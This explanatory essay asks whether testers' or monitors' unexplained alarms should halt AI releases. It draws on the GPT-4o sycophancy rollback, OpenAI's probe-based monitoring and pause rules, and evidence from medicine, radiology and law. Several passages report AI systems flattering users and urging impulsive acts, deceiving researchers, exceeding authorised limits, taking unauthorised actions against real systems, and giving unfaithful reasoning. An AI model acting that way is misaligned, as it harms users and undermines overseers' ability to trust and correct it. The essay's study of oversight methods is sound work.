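# Should unexplained alarms from trusted overseers be allowed to halt AI deployment?

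## What an unexplained alarm is and how one reaches a release decision

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems check them before release and monitor them afterwards, using automated tests, human testers and other AI models. The people and models that do this are called overseers. An unexplained alarm is an overseer's signal that something is wrong with a system, given without reasons because the overseer cannot provide them. For example, an experienced tester may find a new chatbot unsettling to talk to but be unable to name the fault, or a detector that reads a model's internal states may output only a high danger score. Someone must then choose between a halt, which stops or delays the system's release, expansion or continued operation, and an override, which lets it go ahead despite the alarm. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the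 default model in ChatGPT, and later described the decision in unusual detail.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals, the ratings that steer a model towards some responses and away from others during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI system single-mindedly pursues human approval, often through flattery or agreement.

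Before launch, the update went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, but also covered answers in high-stakes conversations such as those about suicide. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing ratings and usage. None of the tests used in the launch decision measured sycophancy.

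OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model in long sessions that the company informally calls "vibe checks". They are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and their job is to catch what the automated tests miss.

The offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users.

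The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI staff could see that the model, in a product with 500 million weekly users, was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began rolling it back fully to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

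OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' unease. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin". After reading the fuller one, Willison (2025) judged that the biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, calling the launch the wrong decision and saying that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as issues that can block a launch, and to block launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. This is a real change of policy but a loose one, because OpenAI did not say how many testers must be uneasy, how strongly, who weighs their unease, or how long a blocked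 launch stays blocked.

For a later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. In A/B tests, users had preferred the responses of the released version, known internally as HH, and had come back to it more often. According to the article, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off and could give specific reasons: it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged it. If the reporters' sources are right, the people who decided on the release had a partial explanation and lacked only a measurement. That would make the case a less pure example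 of an unexplained alarm and the override harder to defend.

Either way, this is one remembered case in which testers' unease proved justified. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, but it has published no count of how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If they had felt uneasy about every version, their unease about HH would have carried no information. There is also no count of the faults they missed. The version OpenAI returned to, GG, was also too sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report whether GG had made any tester uneasy. Halting HH would have spared users the worse version but left them with a milder form of the same fault.

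### What counts as unexplained

An alarm is unexplained when the overseer who raises it has no further reasons to give. This distinguishes it from several other alarms that also reach a decision-maker without full support.

An unexplained alarm offers little content to check, but it usually comes from a known overseer whose record someone could examine. An anonymous alarm, by contrast, includes reasons but no name. Some of the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries did so on condition of anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, and they made many specific allegations. A reader can compare such allegations with other evidence but cannot look up how often the person making them has been right before.

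An unexplained alarm also differs from an objection whose reasons are secret. When a security agency objects to a launch on classified grounds, the remedy is to find a reviewer with the clearance to read its reasons. This doesn't help with a tester who raises an unexplained alarm, because the tester has already disclosed everything they can.

Some reasons are given without a probability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company gave no probability, but it named the danger, so outsiders knew what to test for, and it could point to the internal evaluations that had prompted the worry. OpenAI later placed the model in its "critical" category for cybersecurity.

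The clearest recent example of a halt with fully disclosed reasons is OpenAI's decision to abandon the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (Geo News, 2026) reports that internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers. Because these reasons were disclosed, people can debate the findings and whether they justify a cancellation.

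There is no sharp line between explained and unexplained alarms. An overseer who says "the tone is wrong" has explained more than one who says "something is wrong", but less than one who says "it praises bad business plans". The release decision depends on whether the overseer has said enough for someone else to check.

### A person's unease and a monitor's score

Unexplained alarms come from human overseers, such as the GPT-4o testers, and from monitor models. A monitor model is a model or classifier that reads another model's text, actions or internal states and raises alarms. Some monitor models can write out their reasons, but an activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numerical states, outputs only a score.

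OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that already uses probes of this kind. Its first stage consists of activation classifiers that run on every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces. A worrying score sends the case to more powerful automated investigators but does not stop anything by itself. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. Most of the system beyond the first stage exists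 to turn a bare score into something that a person can assess.

The two kinds of alarm have different weaknesses. An uneasy tester may be tired or influenced by a colleague, but others can ask questions, and the tester may be able to explain the concern a day later. Engineers can't question a probe, but they can run it on thousands of past cases with known answers, far more than a human tester would review, and count its errors.

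Trust in an overseer should rest on a comparison of its past alarms with what later came to light. Overseers can also be trusted because of rank, seniority or reputation. These often accompany a good track record, and organisations easily mistake one for the other. OpenAI cited its testers' credentials, describing them as experienced and very familiar with the Model Spec, but published no record of how their earlier judgments had turned out. Rank may properly determine who has the authority to stop a launch, but it is poor evidence that the launch is dangerous. A chief scientist's bad feeling about a model deserves more weight than a junior tester's only if chief scientists' feelings have proved more reliable.

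### Where an alarm can stop a system

A release decision is really a series of decisions, and an alarm can take effect at any of them.

The earliest stage at which a halt can occur is training. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies were responding to known incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems during tests. The pauses show that a halt at this stage is feasible, but not that either company would order one on a tester's hunch.

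Launch is the most visible point at which an alarm can halt deployment, and the alarm may come from outside the company. OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for weeks after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. For open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may download, launch is also the last point at which a halt can work, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. When OpenAI delayed such a model in July 2025 for further safety testing, its head of research Aidan Clark said it "can't be deprecated", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

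Most closed models are released in stages, so wider release is a separate decision. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days. An alarm during the limited release can stop the wider one without withdrawing the model from anyone.

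The last point at which a halt can happen is during continued service. The return from HH to GG was a halt of this kind, and it took a day even with an earlier version ready. A bill under discussion in the US Congress in August 2026 would have required AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California congressman who supports it. With a delay before launch, the company mostly loses time and revenue, while a withdrawal also takes away something people have come to depend on, and by then some of the harm it was meant to prevent may have happened.

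### The basic measures of an alarm

Whether any of these halts is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right, which a few standard measures define precisely. The table below uses invented numbers for a tester who examined 200 candidate releases. Everyone later learned which of them had a dangerous fault.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester raised an alarm | 12 | 18 | 30 |
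| Tester raised no alarm | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, here 20 of 200, or 10 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which the tester raises an alarm, here 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which the tester raises one, here 18 of 180, or 10 per cent.

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 6, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 6. The odds were 20 to 180, or 1 to 9, before the alarm and are 6 to 9 after it, matching the 12 to 18 in the table's first row. If the ratio were 1, the alarm would carry no information.

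The predictive value is the share of alarms that prove right, here 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. It depends on how common dangerous releases are as well as on the overseer's accuracy. If the same tester reviewed 1,000 releases of which only 20 were dangerous, the same rates would produce 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and the predictive value would fall to about 11 per cent. The absence of an alarm roughly halves the risk, since in the original table 8 of the 170 releases that raised no alarm were dangerous, a little under 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all releases.

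The GPT-4o episode fills only the upper left cell of such a table. The other cells are blank, so nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate, likelihood ratio or predictive value of OpenAI's testers. Medicine has better data because researchers have followed up doctors' gut feelings and counted the false alarms.

### Three answers

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether an unexplained alarm should halt deployment. The main positions are to halt only when the overseer gives reasons, to halt by default, and to halt briefly while the alarm is investigated.

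Under a rule of no halt without reasons, an overseer may voice any doubt, but a release stops only when someone can state a fault that others can check. The rule protects the people who would be harmed by a halt, because they can contest a stated fault but not a feeling. It also limits how many releases are blocked by false alarms. If ten testers each have a veto and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will block about 65 per cent of safe releases. However, the rule makes the decision depend on the tests the company already has, and a human overseer is most useful where those tests have a gap. OpenAI in effect followed this rule in April 2025, when its tests had a gap around sycophancy.

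Under halt by default, an alarm stops the system until someone shows that the alarm is false. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its highest-priority security alerts comes close to this. The rule is workable because each alert concerns a definite event, and staff can usually tell from the logs whether a model crossed a boundary. Nobody can conclusively refute a tester's unease, because it isn't tied to a definite event, so a halt that lasts until refutation may never end. After one or two such halts, a company will find ways to avoid hearing from its testers. The case for halt by default is strongest where a mistake would be severe and irreversible, as with open weights, since even an alarm with a predictive value of 11 per cent could then justify waiting.

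In a short halt, the alarm is a reason to investigate further for a limited time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar pause, though one prompted by observed failures. During limited internal use of a long-running model, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. Investigators of an unexplained alarm start with less evidence. They might still have found the fault in GPT-4o, since two days of live use exposed it and Anthropic had had an evaluation for sycophancy since 2022. But this judgment relies on hindsight, and testers' complaints about tone could easily have led investigators to look for a different problem.

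The position depends on the investigation having a fair chance of finding a real fault. If the investigation has that chance, a search that finds nothing is evidence that the release is safe, and the decision-maker can let the halt lapse with some confidence. Otherwise, the alarm is as strong when the halt ends as it was on the first day, and the decision-maker still has to choose between the other two rules.

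## Deciding whether an alarm without reasons counts as evidence

The choice between these rules depends partly on whether an unexplained alarm is evidence of danger. An alarm is evidence of danger if the overseer is more likely to raise it when a release is dangerous than when it is safe. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, depends on the overseer's error rates, not on the overseer's reasons. If a tester is six times as likely to raise an alarm for a dangerous release as for a safe one, the tester's alarms are as informative as those of an automated test with the same error rates, even if nobody knows why the tester raises them.

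### The dispute over reliability without reasons

Philosophers have debated a similar idea, reliabilism, for decades. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process. The believer need not understand the process. In 1973, David Armstrong, an early defender of this approach, compared a reliable belief to the reading on a reliable thermometer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

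Laurence BonJour's 1980 objection concerns a man called Norman who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York City, though he can give no reason for the belief. BonJour held that Norman is still irrational to believe it, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a guess.

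Someone deciding on a release is judging another person's hunch, whereas Norman's hunch is his own. If a colleague had compared 200 of Norman's announcements with the president's diary and found nearly all of them correct, the colleague would have an ordinary reason to believe the next one, even if Norman still had none. BonJour's case is therefore no objection to relying on an overseer with a known record. It does count against relying on one whose reliability nobody has checked, however good that overseer may in fact be.

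An alarm can still carry some weight when the overseer's reliability hasn't been checked. Suppose a manager thinks a new tester is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first is as good as the tester in the earlier table, with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The second raises alarms at random on 10 per cent of all releases. The manager should then expect an alarm on 35 per cent of dangerous releases and 10 per cent of safe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5, compared with 6 for the tester in the table. At a base rate of 10 per cent, an alarm from the new tester raises the probability of danger to 28 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the tester in the table.

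John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else has that evidence. One of Hardwig's examples is a physics paper whose 99 authors had to rely on one another for parts of the work. This supports deferring to experts, but Hardwig's experts have evidence that other experts can ask to see. A tester with an unexplained alarm has no further evidence to show, so the decision-maker can rely only on the tester's record.

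### What reasons add

A defender of reasons can accept all of this and still point out that a decision-maker loses something without them, most obviously the chance to check the alarm. If a tester says that a chatbot praises bad business plans, anyone can submit twenty bad plans and count how many it praises, so a false alarm may be cleared up in an afternoon. If the tester says only that something is off, colleagues have no such test to run.

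Reasons also help a decision-maker avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose two testers, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, raise alarms about a release when the base rate of danger is 10 per cent. If they reacted to different things and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 36 and the probability of danger is 80 per cent. If both reacted to the same odd turn of phrase, or one had heard the other complaining, the second alarm may add nothing, leaving the probability at 40 per cent. The same problem arises when a tester's unease comes from a poor test result the decision-maker has already counted.

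Finally, an overseer's reasons can show that they are judging a system outside their expertise. A tester with a good record on chatbots may feel just as sure about a system that writes and runs code, but explain the worry in terms that only make sense for a chatbot. Without the explanation, the mismatch is hard to see.

A decision-maker can partly make up for missing reasons by asking what the tester had seen and whom they had spoken to, working out from past cases whether two testers tend to make the same mistakes, and keeping separate records for different kinds of system. These steps take time and data that a company may not have. An alarm without reasons should therefore usually carry less weight than a similar alarm whose reasons have survived a check, but the lack of reasons does not justify ignoring it.

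### Whether a tester could have learned to recognise danger

A decision-maker with no record to consult can still ask whether the overseer has had a chance to learn. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent a career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgments were often good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

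"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine meet the first condition, but picking individual stocks and making long-term political forecasts do not, so experience in them makes people more confident without making them more skilled.

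A person can meet both conditions without being able to name the cues. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that required textbook reasons before acting would have ignored these nurses.

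An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the alarm is right. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates a skilled intuition from a mistaken one, and they consider it normal for professionals to be expert in some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud.

Testers of new AI models probably meet both conditions for some faults. Flattery, evasiveness and a false tone appear in ordinary conversation and recur from one version of a model to the next, and many users soon confirm or contradict a tester's impression. OpenAI's testers had fairly good reason to trust their impressions of GPT-4o, whose sycophancy became obvious within days of launch.

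For rare and severe faults, the conditions are much harder to meet. A tester who suspects that a model would deceive its developers may never have worked with a confirmed case in a comparable model. Companies release few major versions, so testers get little practice, and new training methods may change which signs matter. Feedback is also poor. If the company halts the release and retrains the model, nobody finds out what the original would have done, and if the release goes ahead, a hidden fault may stay hidden for months.

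Feedback can even reinforce bad intuitions. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but didn't wash between patients and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a tester who distrusts a model might push it until it misbehaves, then take the misbehavior as proof that their instincts are good.

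However, recognising that a case is unusual takes less knowledge than working out what is wrong with it. Kahneman and Klein count experts' ability to notice anomalies, even ones they have never seen before, as a mark of real expertise. A tester's sense that a model is unlike its predecessors may therefore deserve trust even if their conclusion that it is dangerous does not. This favours investigating the model over refusing outright to release it.

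When the cues are faint, a statistical method may do better than a person because it uses them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, in which mechanical predictions beat clinicians' judgments in 63 and did worse in 8. This is encouraging for monitor models, but only where engineers have enough similar cases with known outcomes to build them.

### Radiologists and the half-second mammogram

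Radiologists sometimes report that a scan looks bad before they find anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested this impression in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016) by showing experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists rated each image on a 100-point scale from certainly abnormal to certainly normal and then marked on a blank outline where they thought the abnormality was.

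In the experiment with single breasts, the radiologists' ratings separated abnormal images from normal ones with a d′ of 1.16. d′ is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, measured in units of the ratings' spread, and guessing gives a d′ of zero. The radiologists' marks landed on the abnormality no more often than chance would predict. More surprisingly, their ratings were still better than chance, with a d′ of 0.59, when they saw only the healthy-looking breast of a woman with cancer in the other one. In earlier work that Evans and colleagues summarise, people without medical training performed at chance.

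These values are easier to judge as likelihood ratios. If the ratings in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the radiologist calls an image abnormal when its rating falls beyond the midpoint between the curves, a d′ of 1.16 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 72 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 28 per cent. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 2.6. The ratio for the healthy-looking breast is about 1.6. Evans and colleagues put the prevalence of cancer in screening at about 0.3 per cent. An alarm with a ratio of 2.6 would raise the probability of cancer to about 0.8 per cent, which might justify a longer look but not a diagnosis.

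Evans and colleagues also tried to find out what the radiologists were responding to. Pairing breasts from different women, which destroyed the usual symmetry, weakened performance but left it above chance. Breast density did not correlate with the ratings. Most of the signal was in the fine detail, with a d′ of 0.97 for images filtered to contain only fine detail and 0.26 for those containing only coarse structure. Small patches of tissue with no lesion also carried a weak signal. By changing the images and watching the ratings, the experimenters learned part of what the radiologists were responding to, which the radiologists could not have told them.

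Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect but found it weak and variable. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, had 23 readers rate 200 mammograms after seeing each for half a second. They scored each reader by the chance that a randomly chosen image from a woman with cancer would get a worse rating than one from a healthy woman, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The median score was about 81 per cent for visible cancers. It was about 56 per cent for earlier scans that showed no visible sign of the cancer later diagnosed, though 20 of the 23 readers scored above 50.

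Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, tested 39 readers twice on the same 160 images, about seven weeks apart. As a group the readers were about equally accurate both times, but they often gave the same image different ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, readers' agreement with their own earlier ratings had a median of 0.52, and agreement between different readers was 0.31. When each image's ratings were averaged across all 39 readers, the two rounds agreed at 0.96. A single expert's first impression is thus much less reliable than the average of many experts' impressions.

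Gandomkar and colleagues also looked at the images each reader rated most and least abnormal. Of all the images in the study, a quarter showed a current cancer, a quarter came from healthy women, and the rest were earlier scans of women who later developed cancer. Among the 20 images a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed a current cancer and 2 were normal. Among the 20 rated least abnormal, an average of 5 showed a current cancer and 4 were normal. High ratings were therefore informative, but low ratings gave no reassurance. If the same holds in AI testing, a company could take an expert's unease seriously without treating a lack of unease as clearance.

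Gandomkar and colleagues add that, in their earlier work, the radiologists who did best with a half-second view were not necessarily the best at normal reading. Someone's reputation for careful analysis may therefore be a poor guide to the value of their hunches.

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) present the main challenge to these findings in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. They doubted that the radiologists knew nothing about where the abnormality was. They showed 12 experienced readers images that were either normal or contained one distinct mass. In the harder images, seen for a quarter of a second, readers who correctly reported a mass clicked on it 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent expected by chance. Many other clicks fell close by. Carrigan and colleagues then calculated how often lucky guesses would make readers appear to detect a mass without locating it, even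 if they could never do so. For the harder images, guessing was enough to account for the results.

This is a serious objection to the claim that detection and location are separate, but it cannot explain the above-chance ratings of healthy-looking breasts, which contained no mass to locate. The studies that found a signal in such images share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. In either case, the radiologists' alarms were evidence. If Carrigan and colleagues are right, the alarms also contained more information than the radiologists realised. It may therefore be worth asking a tester who cannot explain an alarm to guess its cause, then comparing such guesses with what investigators find.

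Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 untrained people nine training sessions in which the only feedback was the category each image belonged to. Twelve of them improved on every category of mammogram. This suggests that people can develop a useful intuition from correct answers alone, without being told what to look for. However, testers of AI systems tend to lack large numbers of correct answers to learn from.

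### When stated reasons are wrong

The case for requiring reasons depends on people giving the reasons that actually moved them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson disputed that they do in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people cannot observe what causes their judgments, so they often explain them with a plausible theory of what would cause such judgments.

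Language models can produce similarly misleading explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

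In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared a model's explanation with its internal workings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they traced one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Unfaithful reasoning appears to be less common when nobody has planted a hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), measured how often models gave contradictory answers to a question and its reverse while justifying both. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how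 common it is today.

The reason a tester gives for an alarm can be true of the system even if it isn't what prompted the alarm. If a tester says that a model praises bad business plans, colleagues can test that claim whether or not it was the real source of the tester's unease. A reason is therefore useful mainly because it can be checked, and a fluent explanation that nobody has checked should add little to an alarm's weight. But if colleagues test the stated reason, find nothing and dismiss the alarm, they may have ruled out a fault the tester never noticed and left the real one in place.

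If a company requires reasons before it will consider an alarm, it gives overseers a motive to supply them, which makes both mistakes more likely. A monitor model that writes explanations may be more convenient than an activation probe, but the explanations do not make it more accurate.

### A detective's hunch and a dog's alert

American courts have had to decide what officials may do in response to unexplained alarms such as a police officer's hunch. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. State of Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with decades of experience, noticed two men on a street corner but could not say exactly what first drew his attention. He kept watching as they took turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in total, and conferred with a third man. Suspecting a planned robbery, McFadden stopped the three men,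 patted them down, and found guns on two of them.

The Court upheld the search but gave no weight to a bare hunch. It required an officer to point to "specific and articulable facts" that would justify the intrusion. McFadden's experience still mattered because it helped him interpret what he saw. In effect, his unexplained suspicion justified watching, which needed no legal permission, and watching gave him the facts that justified the search.

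In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court held that an alert from Aldo, a drug-detection dog, gave an officer probable cause to search Clayton Harris's truck. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. The Court accepted the alert even though a dog cannot state articulable facts and probable cause is a more demanding standard than the one McFadden had to meet. According to FindLaw's summary, probable cause requires only a "fair probability" of the kind on which reasonable people act.

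The courts disagreed about how to establish the dog's reliability. Florida's highest court had required records of the dog's performance in the field, including unverified alerts, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. The US Supreme Court rejected this as a fixed requirement. The State of Tennessee's *LET Legal Update Florida v. Harris* reproduces its reasoning that field records can miss a dog's failures and overstate its false alarms. If the dog does not alert, officers usually do not search, so they never learn what it missed. If it alerts and they find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the trainers know where the drugs are.

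The Court therefore accepted training and testing records as evidence of reliability, but let defendants challenge them. The ABA Journal's *Drug dog's sniff was 'up to snuff'* reports that Aldo had completed a 120-hour course in narcotics detection and a 40-hour refresher. A court can presume that a dog's alert is good if a genuine organisation has certified the dog, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tests it.

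The difference between the two cases depends on more than accuracy. McFadden may have been a better detector of robbers than Aldo was of drugs, but nobody had tested him. Requiring articulable facts also lets a judge review an officer who might otherwise stop anyone he disliked. A dog has no such motive, although its handler may influence it. Like the judge, a company has reason to want to review a tester who can delay a launch.

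The Court's argument about field records applies closely to AI overseers. Because a company's own releases give poor feedback, controlled tests with known faults are often the better source of error rates. But how far a test can be trusted depends on its design. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that drug-dog training is neither regulated nor standardised, so programmes may vary greatly. An AI monitor's certificate would have the same weakness if the faults in the test were easier to find than those in the models the monitor is meant to watch.

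## How often doctors' unexplained alarms prove right

Medicine has the best record of unexplained alarms because, in several studies, doctors wrote down their gut feelings before anyone knew what was wrong with the patient. Researchers then followed up all the patients, including those who hadn't made the doctor uneasy. Together, these records fill all four cells of the table that the GPT-4o episode left mostly blank. The timing matters because a doctor may well remember having felt uneasy after learning that a child had meningitis, but has little reason to remember it if the patient recovered.

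### How researchers define and record a gut feeling

Researchers had to define doctors' unexplained alarms before they could count them. In *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*, Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) asked 27 Dutch and Belgian general practitioners (GPs) and former GPs with teaching or research roles to rate proposed statements over four rounds. A statement passed if at least 70 per cent of them rated it 7 or more out of 9. The panel defined a "sense of alarm" as a GP's uneasy feeling, out of concern about a possible bad outcome, when specific indications are lacking. It defined a "sense of reassurance" as a secure feeling about how the patient's problem will develop, even if the diagnosis is uncertain.

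A sense of alarm is slightly broader than an unexplained alarm. The panel rejected a longer definition under which the doctor cannot express the feeling in specific terms, though members may have disliked other parts of that definition. A doctor who could give some reasons can therefore still report a sense of alarm. The panel also agreed that the feeling fades as the diagnosis becomes clearer.

Stolper, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2013), in *Family physicians' diagnostic gut feelings are measurable*, turned the agreed statements into the Gut Feelings Questionnaire. In its original form, the doctor rates six statements on a five-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Two of these are that something about the patient does not add up and that the case calls for an earlier follow-up or referral than usual. In a seventh item, the doctor reports whether something is wrong,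 everything fits, or they cannot say.

In a test of the questionnaire, 49 experienced family physicians applied it to written cases based on real patients. Their answers agreed well with a classification based on an earlier group's answers (0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody can independently check whether a doctor is having a gut feeling, so the test shows only that doctors understand the questions in a similar way. Some of the items are also about planned action, and a doctor who could fully explain their worry would agree with those too.

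*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022) used a later, 11-item version of the questionnaire, with the direct question at both the beginning and the end. If the doctor answers "not applicable" but agrees with any one of four alarm statements, the consultation counts as one with a sense of alarm, even though the doctor did not report one.

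### Gut feelings about children who did not seem seriously ill

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) is the study closest to the problem of an unexplained alarm. It covered 3,890 children and teenagers in Flanders, Belgium, who had seen a GP or community paediatrician in 2004 with a recent illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded two judgments. The "clinical impression" was whether the illness seemed serious from the history, observation and examination. The "gut feeling" was an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Researchers counted doctors who answered that they were unsure whether they had a gut feeling as having one.

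Van den Bruel and colleagues counted an alarm as right if the child had a serious infection. They defined this in advance as at least 24 hours in hospital with one of a list of diagnoses, including pneumonia, sepsis and meningitis. The panel that decided which children met this definition did not know what the doctors had recorded.

Doctors had assessed 3,369 of the children as not seriously ill, and six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. When a doctor had a gut feeling that one of these children was seriously ill, it contradicted the doctor's own assessment, much as the GPT-4o testers' unease contradicted good test results.

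| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling that something was wrong | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

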